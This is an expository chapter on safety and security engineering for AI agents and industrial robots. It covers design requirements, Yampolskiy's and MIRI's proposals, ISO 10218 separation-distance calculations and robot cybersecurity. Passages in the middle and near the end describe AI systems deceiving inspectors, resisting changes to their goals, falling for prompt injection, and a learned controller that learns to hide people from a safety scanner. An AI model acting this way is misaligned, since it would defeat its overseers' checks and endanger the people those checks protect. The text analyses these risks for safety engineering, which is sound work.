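# Security Engineering for Increasingly Intelligent Machines

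## What it means to make safety and security design requirements

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, plants and vehicles from harming people by accident, while security engineering tries to stop people from deliberately doing harm through them. Designers of flight controls and nuclear reactors have practised safety engineering for decades. Since the 1990s, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued that intelligent machines need both disciplines from the start of the design. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published a call to arms on the subject in 1994, and a year later M. Rodd asked in an engineering journal whether safe AI was possible. The idea didn't have a name or anything like a programme until about fifteen years after that.

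Suppose a company builds a software agent to pay its suppliers. (An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, in software or through a robot body, to reach a goal.) The company could get the agent paying invoices correctly, declare it finished, and then add protection, such as a filter that holds back unusual payments. Or, before building anything, it could require that no payment above a fixed sum leave the account without a person's approval, and not consider the agent finished until someone has shown that this holds. The two agents might end up much alike, filter included. But when the requirement comes first, a failed check means the agent is unfinished, whereas a company that added protection late has a defect in a finished product and will face pressure to ship it and patch it later.

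A design requirement here is a property that a system must be shown to have before it counts as finished. Safety is different from accuracy. *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for classifiers), a 2026 paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that many approaches to responsible AI confuse safety with better functioning, and so push responsibility onto front-line developers or users.

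How a requirement enters a system that learns from data is less obvious. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, takes up the question of whether safety should be a constraint, a term in the training loss, or a choice of architecture. The choice matters more than it may seem to. Let $E$ be the number of tasks per thousand that the payment agent gets wrong, and $H$ the number of runs per thousand in which it does harm. With a loss term, designers train the agent to minimise

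$$E + \lambda H,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price they put on harm. If $\lambda = 10$, training will prefer a version that does harm once more per thousand runs, provided it also gets eleven more tasks right. With a constraint, designers minimise $E$ only among versions for which $H \le h$, and no gain in accuracy buys a breach of the limit $h$. An architectural choice removes the means of harm, for instance by never giving the agent the credentials for large payments. A loss term may well produce a safe agent, but it doesn't amount to a requirement, because somebody still has to compare $H$ with a limit afterwards. And a constraint is only as good as the range of situations in which somebody measured $H$.

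### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to harm. A self-driving car that follows the vehicle ahead too closely is in a hazardous state even if nothing has happened, because a sudden stop in front would cause a collision. A threat is someone or something that may deliberately cause harm through a system, such as a thief who wants to take over the car's steering by radio. A safeguard is any part of a design or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as automatic braking or a rule that a mechanic must inspect the brakes every year.

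*Unsafe at any AUC* describes an approach in which analysts first define the losses they want to avoid and then look for hazards, the states that lead to those losses. Because hazards come before the accident, engineers can redesign the system so that a hazard cannot arise, or add controls that return the system to normal when one does.

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by asking whether the specification was right. Suppose the specification requires a car to keep a gap in which it could stop on a dry road. Engineers verify this by driving the car round a track at every permitted speed and confirming that the gap is always long enough. The car can still slide into the vehicle ahead on an icy road, because the specification doesn't mention ice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for technical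 research, borrows what it calls the classic framework of safety engineering: specify the desired behaviour, design a system that meets the specification, and verify that it does. Both the design and the verification depend on the specification being right.

*When Openness Fails* (2025) summarises the discipline of system safety, which treats safety as a property of the whole system. On this view, the car's safety depends on how the driving software and the brakes work together, whether something enforces the required braking distance, and whether the dashboard shows the driver a fault in time. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its own specification, so checking the components one at a time isn't enough to establish that the car is safe.

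### Accidents and attacks

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper divides a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to exploit it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary do so.

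The paper's example comes from computer networks. A sender transmits a message $m$ with a checksum $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. The receiver recomputes the number and compares it with $S$. If noise on the line has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can replace $m$ with $m'$ and send $\mathrm{CRC}(m')$ with it. To protect against attackers, the sender uses a message authentication code, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which depends on a secret key $k$. An attacker without the key cannot produce a matching number. Both methods detect changes caused by noise, so an engineer who tested only against noise would have no reason to prefer the message authentication code.

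When an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, Lin and colleagues consider this a security breach that caused a safety failure. The car's braking software may have passed all of its makers' tests because none of them included an attacker sending the commands. Safety flaws can also create security vulnerabilities. A language model that too readily accepts whatever text it reads has a safety flaw, which an attacker can exploit through prompt injection, planting text in the model's input that it wrongly treats as an instruction.

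*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) concludes that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malevolent people is not a functional safety mechanism. This seems about right for a machine that takes instructions over a network, and it is the main reason to write the safety and security requirements together. It is too strict as a general rule, because a banister is a good safety device even though a vandal could saw through it.

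### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says he coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010. He presented the idea at a conference in Thessaloniki in 2011, and the paper appeared in 2013. The paper criticized machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) objected that most publications in machine ethics were purely philosophical and argued about which moral convictions to install, such as Kantian or utilitarian ones. He thought no single code could satisfy all of humanity because ethical norms are not universal. He also argued that a machine that passed a moral version of the Turing test would behave only about as well as a person, and people do immoral things that nobody should accept from a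 product. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding" and did not debate right and wrong.

In an interview published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he described this in terms of product design, where the maker's only concern is liability and the question is whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. His example was a military drone, which has to make an ethical decision if it picks its own human targets, but not if it locates possible targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. He granted that real cases are less clear-cut.

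The subtitle of the 2013 paper calls machine ethics "a wrong approach", but the text asks only that engineering work supplement the philosophy. The milder claim is easier to defend, because somebody still has to write the specification. Requiring a machine to be "law abiding" brings back many of the disagreements about norms that Yampolskiy hoped to leave behind, since the machine needs some interpretation of the law to obey it. Under his proposal, though, people settle those disagreements before the machine runs, in a document that others can inspect.

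He also set the new field a grand challenge, which was to develop safety mechanisms for machines that can design their own successors as well as a human engineer could. These mechanisms must still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement with no person involved. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could verify. He acknowledged that errors multiply as systems grow more complex, that a single bug in a self-improving system would void every guarantee, and that a hardware fault could introduce that bug after the design was complete. Until somebody met the challenge, he wanted review boards, like those for medical research, to examine AI projects and restrict any that might lead to uncontrolled general intelligence.

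### Yampolskiy and Fox on general intelligence

The expanded version of the paper, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a different argument. In it, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox consider machines of roughly human ability or above. They write that the safety mechanism "cannot be a rule or constraint on the behavior of the AI", because a machine smarter than the people who wrote the rules could find its way round them. They argue that it must lie in the machine's goals, which have to be safe and stable from the beginning.

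Yampolskiy's argument changed between the two papers, as his responses to the economist Robin Hanson show. Both papers quote Hanson's view that people should care less about robots' values than about whether robots obey a shared law. In the 2013 paper, Yampolskiy quotes this view with approval. In the paper with Fox, he accepts it for machines near the human level but says it is incorrect to extend it to far more capable machines. Law works on people because they fear punishment and gain from cooperation, and a machine much more powerful than any state would have neither motive.

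Their alternative relies on the claim that a system working towards a goal will normally resist changes to that goal, since a change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. They borrow an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not now want people killed. If the first version of a machine has the right goals, the machine will therefore help preserve them, but a machine with slightly wrong goals would protect those just as strongly. The specification has to be right the first time, and Yampolskiy and Fox think it must cover the whole complex of human values, since a machine that pursued only one of them, such as happiness, could produce a disaster.

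They did not claim to know how to do this. They wrote that they could not yet formally prove that a machine would keep its goals, and that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, might rule out some such proofs. They regarded keeping an AI in sealed hardware as a stopgap.

Yampolskiy later took a bleaker view. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him for MIRI, suggested that safety engineering might be enough for the limited systems of the time, whereas fully autonomous general machines would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering works only on machines that are not fully autonomous. He added that fully autonomous machines can never be safe, so nobody should build them. He did not expect to persuade the world of this, and thought confinement and safety engineering would at best delay the trouble. He repeated the view in 2016, when he and his co-author wrote that the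 best anyone could achieve was a probabilistically safe system. If a design requirement is something a system must satisfy before it counts as finished, and Yampolskiy, who set this one, thinks no fully autonomous machine can satisfy it, then the requirement is an argument against building such machines. For less autonomous machines, a weaker requirement with a stated probability of failure would have to suffice.

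### MIRI's division of the work

In 2014 MIRI published an agenda that turned the general call into two groups of research projects. One group, verification-directed research, is about how people could become more confident that a complex system matches its specification. For example, researchers could make AI systems more transparent to inspection. MIRI observes that developers often promote a technique after it succeeds on some set of problems, without knowing why it worked, and that understanding when and why it works would support stronger guarantees. Researchers could also extend formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, to systems that adapt, including by developing methods for verifying an agent again after it has changed.

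In requirements-directed research, researchers identify properties people would want in a generally intelligent machine and try to build toy models that have them. One project is to formalise stability in an agent that rewrites itself. People might tolerate a few errors in such an agent's speech synthesis, but they would want strong assurance about the part that approves further changes. Another project is to find ways for an agent to improve its model of what its users want, since nobody can write by hand a set of goals that would be safe in every situation.

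MIRI put most of its own effort into requirements because it judged that this would do more for theoretical understanding. It also saw a field with no established problems, journals or supervisors, where a small group could still find easy results. Its agenda treats requirements and verification as complementary, because verification cannot establish safety if nobody understands what kind of system they want. Between the two it places formal validation, which means methods for checking that the properties being verified are the right ones. MIRI also expects less certainty from proof than Yampolskiy's challenge requires. A formal proof about an AI system rests on assumptions about that system and its surroundings, so MIRI counts it only as strong probabilistic evidence.

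The agenda cited covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information, to answer the objection that it was too early to start. Security researchers studied these channels successfully decades before anyone saw one in the wild. This one example shows that early work can be useful, but it is weak evidence of how often it is.

### Why intelligence changes the problem

Some of the difficulties are ordinary engineering problems on a larger scale. A general-purpose machine will operate in many kinds of situations, which makes it hard to write a complete specification or build a test environment that resembles real use. The difficulty MIRI considered new concerns the machine's model of the people around it.

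A machine that solves problems in the world needs a model of the world, and a better model makes the machine more useful. The people who build, test and correct the machine are part of that world, and their beliefs partly determine whether it reaches its goal, because they can change it or switch it off. A planner that searches widely for ways to reach its goal can therefore find actions that work by changing what its programmers believe, such as behaving during a safety inspection in whatever way makes the machine look safer than it is. This requires no malice or humanlike motives. In MIRI's account, a deceptive machine is simply one whose planning algorithm has identified a human misconception as useful.

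Engineers can load a bridge cable in a laboratory until it snaps and apply the result to the bridge, because the cable behaves the same way in both places. But if a component has a model of the test and makes plans that depend on the outcome, its behaviour in the test may not represent its later behaviour, and more tests of the same kind will not fix this. MIRI made this argument in 2014 on theoretical grounds alone.

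A machine with a misaligned goal does not fit neatly into the division between safety and security. Under the definitions of Lin and colleagues, it is a safety problem, since no malicious person is involved. But a checksum fails against a person who knows the formula and works around it, and a capable planner could do the same with a safeguard it has modelled. An engineer who treats the problem as an accident may defend against random errors when the situation calls for a secret key.

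### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) dispute what they call the Engineering Conception. On this view, safety engineering has distinctive methods, and work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies them to AI. They find this view suggested in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that such a border would exclude work that engineering methods don't produce. This includes arguments that almost any capable agent would have reason to seek power, which are central to the field. It also includes estimates of catastrophic risk, philosophical work on what it means to align a machine with human interests, and a proposal to license models by the computing power used in training. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that if funders and governments took the border seriously, such work would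 be passed over whatever its merits, and companies could profess a commitment to safety while ignoring it. They would rather include in the field any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

MIRI's 2015 essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* had drawn a similar boundary by comparing AI to a Moon mission. Safety engineers make sure that the rocket does not explode and that the crew can escape if it does. They have to work with the people who build the rocket, and the essay says the same of AI. But working out how to aim a rocket at the Moon takes calculus and a theory of gravity, and MIRI compared its own research, which it called alignment, to this theoretical work. A footnote remarks that Yampolskiy's "AI safety engineering" includes some of what MIRI would call alignment research, so part of the disagreement is about terminology.

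Defenders of the engineering approach can answer some of the remaining objections well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say they oppose only the strong claim that engineering defines the field, not the weaker claim that developers should apply the lessons of safety engineering to AI. Design requirements depend only on the weaker claim. Safety engineering also covers more than its critics sometimes acknowledge, including much of governance. The approach in *Unsafe at any AUC* covers as much of a system's development, operation and management as an analyst needs to trace the paths to a loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessments that test whether a critical system keeps working despite human error, insider threats and failed components, and that examine how AI deployments interact with social, economic and political structures.

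The theory of power-seeking still doesn't fit the Engineering Conception, but it is useful to engineers because an argument that capable agents tend to acquire resources gives them a hazard to list, whoever worked it out. The Engineering Conception therefore looks too narrow as an account of what the field includes, though the case for design requirements doesn't depend on it. One objection is harder to answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. An engineer can still follow the old procedure to list the hazards of a machine that makes its own plans, but she has far fewer accident reports to work from.

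## How industrial robots are made safe and secure

Makers of industrial robots have decades of experience that designers of autonomous agents lack. General Motors used a programmable arm called the Unimate to move die castings in the early 1960s, according to the American National Standards Institute's guide *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now set out much of the safety practice. ISO 12100 describes how to assess and reduce the risks of any machine, ISO 13849-1 covers the control circuits that protect people, and ISO 10218 adds the requirements specific to industrial robots.

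Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to lift metal castings off a conveyor and load them into a milling machine. The arm moves at up to 1.5 metres per second, and a few times each shift a worker approaches it to clear a jam. The arm's manufacturer can't say whether this is safe, because the answer depends on the gripper, the castings and where the worker stands. Part 1 of ISO 10218 therefore treats the bare robot as an incomplete machine and applies to its manufacturer. Part 2 applies to the integrator, whoever builds the arm into a working cell, even if that is the factory itself. It covers the safety of the whole "robot application", which includes the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery (ISO, 2025).

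### From the risk assessment to a safeguard

The integrator starts by listing what people will do near the arm and how each task could hurt them. The gripper could crush a hand against the milling machine, a casting could fall, or the arm could start up while a worker is clearing a jam. She must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching across the conveyor to save time. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause and found that the list of tasks to consider had grown from 10 to 22, and now ranges from commissioning and software integration to disposal. The integrator still has to identify the hazards herself, because no standard can list them for her particular installation. ISO notes that a small load such as a hot metal bolt may be harmful, while a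 large one such as a box of paper tissues may be harmless.

ISO 12100 then sets the order in which she reduces the risks. She first tries to remove each hazard by design, for example by rounding the edges of the gripper or moving the conveyor so that workers can clear jams from outside the arm's reach. Next, she guards against the remaining hazards with a fence, or with a sensor that stops the arm. She relies on warnings, instructions and training only for the risks that are still left.

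The order makes sense because removing a hazard protects people whatever they do, while a guard has to work when it is needed, and a warning helps only a worker who has read it, remembers it and isn't in a hurry. The same three categories apply to the payment agent from the previous section. Withholding the credentials for large payments removes a hazard by design, a filter on unusual payments is a guard, and an instruction in the manual to check the agent's work is a warning.

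For the castings arm, the integrator cannot eliminate the collision hazard through design, because the arm needs its strength and speed to do its job. A fence would protect the worker but make every jam slow to clear, so she chooses a laser scanner near the floor that stops the arm when somebody comes too close.

### Safety functions and performance levels

The scanner, the logic that reads it and the switches that cut the motion together carry out a protective stop. This is a safety function, meaning a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what a designer must write down about each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, the permitted response time, and the operating modes in which the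 function must be active. The designer also specifies what happens if the power fails (the gripper shouldn't drop the casting), which function takes priority when two conflict, and when the machine may restart. The restart condition matters here because a worker crouching behind the milling machine may be out of the scanner's view. Somebody has to review the whole specification before circuit design begins, so it is a design requirement in the sense used earlier.

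The specification also includes a performance level, a grade from a to e that limits how often the function may fail dangerously, leaving the arm running when it should stop. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a page of product documentation, gives the permitted band for each grade, and Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* lists the same numbers for the 2006 edition of the standard. The last column below converts the upper end of each band into years of continuous running.

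| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper end, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The 2025 edition sets a default level of d for both the protective stop and the function that holds an arm to reduced speed, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Reduced speed may be no more than 250 mm/s. The emergency stop button needs only level c. A designer may depart from a default only after a more thorough risk assessment.

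At level d, dangerous failures are rare for a single arm but can add up across a fleet. A thousand arms running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so at the highest failure rate the level allows, their protective stops could fail dangerously about nine times a year. Such a failure injures someone only if a person approaches the arm before anyone notices the fault, so the circuits test themselves. According to DGUV, in one of the standard's circuit designs, the tests must run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or immediately each time it is needed, soon enough to prevent harm. In the most demanding design, even two undetected faults together must not disable the function.

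These rates cover hardware that wears out or breaks, but not mistakes in the specification. If the integrator sets the scanner's field too small, the arm will stop too late every time, even though every component works and the circuit still meets level d. ISO 13849-1 addresses such systematic failures by requiring a plan for managing functional safety. It also has a separate requirement to avoid common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Neither requirement produces a failure rate like those in the table.

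### How far away the arm must begin to stop

The integrator now has to work out how large the scanner's field should be. Let $v_h$ be the speed of the person walking towards the arm and $v_r$ the speed of the arm towards the person. The system takes a time $T_r$ to react and the arm a further time $T_s$ to stop. If the arm brakes uniformly, its average speed while braking is half of $v_r$, and the required distance is

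$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + C,$$

where $C$ collects the safety margins. Take a person at 1.6 m/s, the arm at 1.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.4 s and margins of 0.2 m.

- The person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m before the arm is still.
- The arm travels 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m before the brakes act.
- It travels another ½ × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 m while braking.
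- The margins add 0.20 m.

The arm must therefore begin to stop when the person is 1.45 m away. The person's own walking accounts for more than half of that distance. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.31 m, because the person and the arm both keep moving during it.

The formula has the same structure as the one in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the specification's formula, which include three separate margins. One covers how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and the other two cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 took over most of the specification's requirements and has a binding annex on separation distance, which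 an integrator would use today.

Standards also constrain the inputs. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that ISO 13855, the general standard for placing safeguards, fixes the approach speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Using the higher figure would raise the calculated distance from 1.45 to 1.65 m. For robots without a built-in function that limits stopping time or distance, Part 1 requires the manufacturer to measure stopping at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of the maximum speed, load and reach. A single measurement wouldn't be enough, because a heavily loaded, outstretched arm will usually take longer to stop than an empty one.

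*Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes that a person approaches at no more than 0.8 m/s, given the size of the workspace in its experiments. At that speed, the castings arm would need a separation distance of only 1.05 m. The assumption may be reasonable at a small bench, but that distance would not protect a worker who walks briskly.

An arm that stops dead every time someone comes within 1.45 m will lose a lot of production, so integrators often let it slow down instead. The same equation gives the highest speed the arm may have at each distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves it for speed, assuming a constant braking deceleration $a$ and therefore a stopping time of $v_r/a$:

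$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h.$$

The castings arm brakes from 1.5 m/s to a stop in 0.4 s, so $a$ is 3.75 m/s². At 1.45 m the formula gives 1.5 m/s, as expected. At 1 m the arm may move at about 0.97 m/s, at 0.5 m it may move at 0.25 m/s, and at 0.36 m it must be stopped.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells that work roughly this way. A horizontally mounted scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while the warning field is clear, reduces its speed linearly with the person's distance as they cross that field, and stops when they reach the protective field. For the castings arm, a straight line from 1.5 m/s at 1.45 m down to zero at 0.36 m stays below the permitted speed between those points, because the graph of $v_{\max}$ against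 distance bulges upwards. The arm runs slightly slower than it could, but the linear rule is easier to check.

### When the arm may touch someone

Some tasks require a person and a robot to work within reach of each other, which leaves no useful separation distance. The alternative is to allow contact but limit its force. Separate limits apply to quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps a hand against something, and transient contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that can move away. The 2025 edition lists limits for 29 regions of the body.

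Each region has a limit on force and another on pressure, which is force divided by area. A push of 150 newtons exerts 15 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 300 newtons per square centimetre through the half-square-centimetre corner of a casting. IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp tools and workpieces, and force limits for broad surfaces such as the robot's arm.

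*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* gives a formula that turns a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$ that has to absorb the energy of the collision. If the arm's moving mass is $m_r$ and the body part's is $m_h$, the energy of their relative motion is $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2/(1/m_r + 1/m_h)$. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force $F_{\max}$ holds $F_{\max}^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives

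$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}.$$

With illustrative values of 150 N for the force limit, 25,000 N/m for the stiffness, 10 kg for the arm and 40 kg for the person, the speed limit is about 0.34 m/s. Doubling the arm's moving mass lowers it to 0.26 m/s. Both speeds are far below the 1.5 m/s that the castings arm needs, so the integrator keeps the scanner. The castings' corners are another problem, because they could exceed a pressure limit even at a speed that meets the force limit.

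The formula treats the body as a spring, which is only an approximation. The 2025 edition therefore requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures on the finished application, as Hartmann and colleagues explain. The annex that lists the numerical limits is informative, so the limits are guidance, not requirements.

### What the 2025 edition changed

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Its most visible result is a longer list of safety functions. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the working group and is responsible for compliance at the manufacturer Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 1 requires more than 20, where the 2011 edition required "just a few". She says that every robot manufacturer, including her own, now has gaps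 to close. She expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

The comparison somewhat overstates how much safer the robots will become. She says the new edition mainly spells out what careful readers could already infer from the old one. Her example is a new safety factor for lifting. She knew of no problems caused by its absence, since a robot that couldn't lift its load wouldn't work. Explicit requirements still help buyers compare products against the same list.

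The 2011 edition also set level d as the general requirement for safety functions, whatever the robot's size. The new edition puts robots in Class I if the moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. Class I robots usually need only level b. The castings arm moves far too fast for Class I, so it goes into Class II with nearly every other industrial robot.

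Most of ISO/TS 15066 is now part of the main standard, so its rules for robots that work alongside people are now requirements rather than a supplement. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be collaborative. An arm with gentle force limits is still dangerous when it holds a knife, which a buyer of a "collaborative robot" might easily overlook.

### Why robot safety came to include security

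The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 contained nothing on cybersecurity. An attacker outside the building had few ways to reach a robot arm controlled from a cabinet beside it. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), by the safety-component maker IDEC, attributes the new attention to security partly to robots now connecting to other equipment and systems.

Connecting a robot to a network can make its separation distance inadequate. Suppose an intruder on the factory network raises the arm's speed limit from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s and changes nothing else. With the same brakes, the arm now needs about 2.5 m to stop safely, but the scanner still triggers at 1.45 m. The arm is therefore still moving when it reaches the worker, even though the scanner, logic and brakes all work as specified.

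Performance levels do not account for attacks, because they are rates of random failure. The estimate of nine dangerous failures a year across a thousand arms assumed that the arms fail independently. If all thousand share a software flaw, one attacker could disable every protective stop on the same day. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 leaves IT security to other documents, while acknowledging that IT security can affect safety functions.

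ISO 10218 now requires manufacturers and integrators to assess cyber threats. Hartmann and colleagues report that if a manufacturer's assessment finds that a threat could create a risk, the robot needs secured interfaces, user authentication and encrypted communication. Software settings for safety functions must carry a checksum. Since a checksum doesn't stop a deliberate attacker, Part 2 of the standard also requires protection against unauthorised changes. A wireless control pendant must pair with one identified robot and detect a lost signal. These requirements protect against both an attacker with a transmitter and a worker who picks up the wrong pendant.

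ISO (2025) describes the new cybersecurity requirements in Part 1 as applying only as far as they concern robot safety, so they would seem not to cover the theft of production data. They also lead to protection only against threats that the manufacturer's assessment identifies. The factory must do its part to keep the cell secure, and the integrator must tell it which updates and other measures this requires.

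### Approval

Before the factory can use the arm, the integrator has to show that it meets each requirement. A table in Part 2 pairs requirements with methods such as inspection, measurement and practical tests. For the castings arm, she might load the gripper with the heaviest casting, move a test object into the scanner's field from several directions, and compare the measured stopping times with the 0.4 s in her calculation. She then hands over a manual that states each safety function's performance level, inputs, outputs and response time.

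In the European Union, a machine that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that both parts of the new ISO 10218 became harmonised under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The presumption applies to the robot application as assessed. If the factory later fits a different gripper or has the arm load glass, somebody has to revisit the risk assessment.

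### The assumptions behind the practice

All of this depends on a known workspace. ISO 10218 covers workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. The integrator knows where these workers can approach from and assumes a maximum speed for them. These assumptions still hold if a learned controller, trained on data, replaces the arm's written program, as long as the arm stays in its cell. The 1.45 m distance depends on how fast the arm can move and how well it brakes, not on how the controller chooses its movements.

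The assumption fails when the robot leaves the cell. A walking robot may approach the light curtain meant to protect people from it, and its stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance. On a public street, a robot must interpret the situation even to decide whether to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) recounts how a self-driving taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software misread the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The scanner beside the castings arm needs no such interpretation, since any object in its field stops the arm. For a software agent, the workspace is the set of accounts and systems it can reach. That set grows whenever someone adds a connection, and no standard gives an upper limit on how quickly a problem can arise.

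Robot engineers also assume a fixed task. The integrator assesses the task program as part of the application, alongside the gripper and the castings. A learned controller that follows spoken requests could be moving castings in the morning and opening boxes with a blade in the afternoon. The separation distance would still hold if the integrator had calculated it for the arm's top speed and heaviest load, but her list of hazards and any measurements of contact pressure would be out of date. She could assess the arm for the worst object anyone might hand it, but it would then have to run more slowly. The assumption is even less valid for a software agent, which works out its own steps as it goes, so nobody can review them all beforehand.

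Robot arms are also easier to safeguard because the harm they can do is measurable. Engineers can express nearly all of the dangers in metres, newtons and seconds, and a cheap sensor can check those quantities many times a second, even when the arm has a learned controller. Harm from software agents is only partly measurable in this way. A program can compare a payment's amount with a limit, but an email that sends a spreadsheet to a supplier may be routine or a serious leak, depending on what the spreadsheet contains and who is entitled to see it. No instrument measures that, so the safeguard has to rely on a judgement that may be wrong.

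Finally, the controller must have no motive to defeat its safeguards. A conventional program moves the arm along its path whether or not the scanner works, so the scanner is no more likely to fail when a person approaches than at any other time. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise any motive for people to defeat a safety function, since a worker whose machine stops too often may tape over the sensor. The standard has no such provision for the controller, and its section on software contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

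A learned controller could acquire something like the worker's motive for defeating a safeguard, without any intention to cause harm. If its training rewards short cycle times, and the arm slows whenever the scanner detects someone, training will favour movements that trigger the scanner less often. Some of those movements will keep the arm clear of people, but others might hide a person from the scanner behind a casting. Failures would then cluster when someone needs protection, so a rate of one failure per million hours would no longer describe the risk.

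How much this matters depends on what the controller can alter. The rules in ISO 13849-1 for changing safety settings apply to manual changes by authorised people, not to automated ones. An integrator can respect that by keeping the scanner and its logic on a separate circuit that the learned controller cannot alter, which leaves blind spots as the main worry. Software agents often lack this separation, because the agent, its permissions and its activity log may all be files on machines that it can write to.

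## Finding hazards and threats before the design is fixed

The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had sensors in its legs so that its computer could shut off the descent engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded on the way down, the jolt set off the sensors. The computer shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground, and the fall destroyed the lander. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018) in *STPA Handbook*, no component failed. The sensors picked up a vibration within their design range, and the software responded to a touchdown signal as its specification required. Engineers expected the legs to produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software requirements.

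Older methods of hazard analysis concentrate on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer works out how each part of a machine could fail, how often, and with what result. This suits a relay or a laser scanner. But the method assumes that parts fail independently and behave the same in the machine as on a test bench, and both assumptions can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A ventilation system should have cleared the smoke, but the battery fault had also shut down the unit that powered the system's valves. This is called a common-cause failure. The Mars lander is a harder case, because even perfect failure rates for every part wouldn't have revealed the problem.

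Leveson and Thomas recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts look for ways a system could reach a harmful state, whether or not anything in it has broken. They can begin when the design is only a sketch and changes are still cheap. The STPA handbook claims that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the older methods did, and many more, at lower cost. That claim deserves some caution because it comes from the method's developers, who cite workshop presentations as evidence.

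### Losses, hazards and constraints

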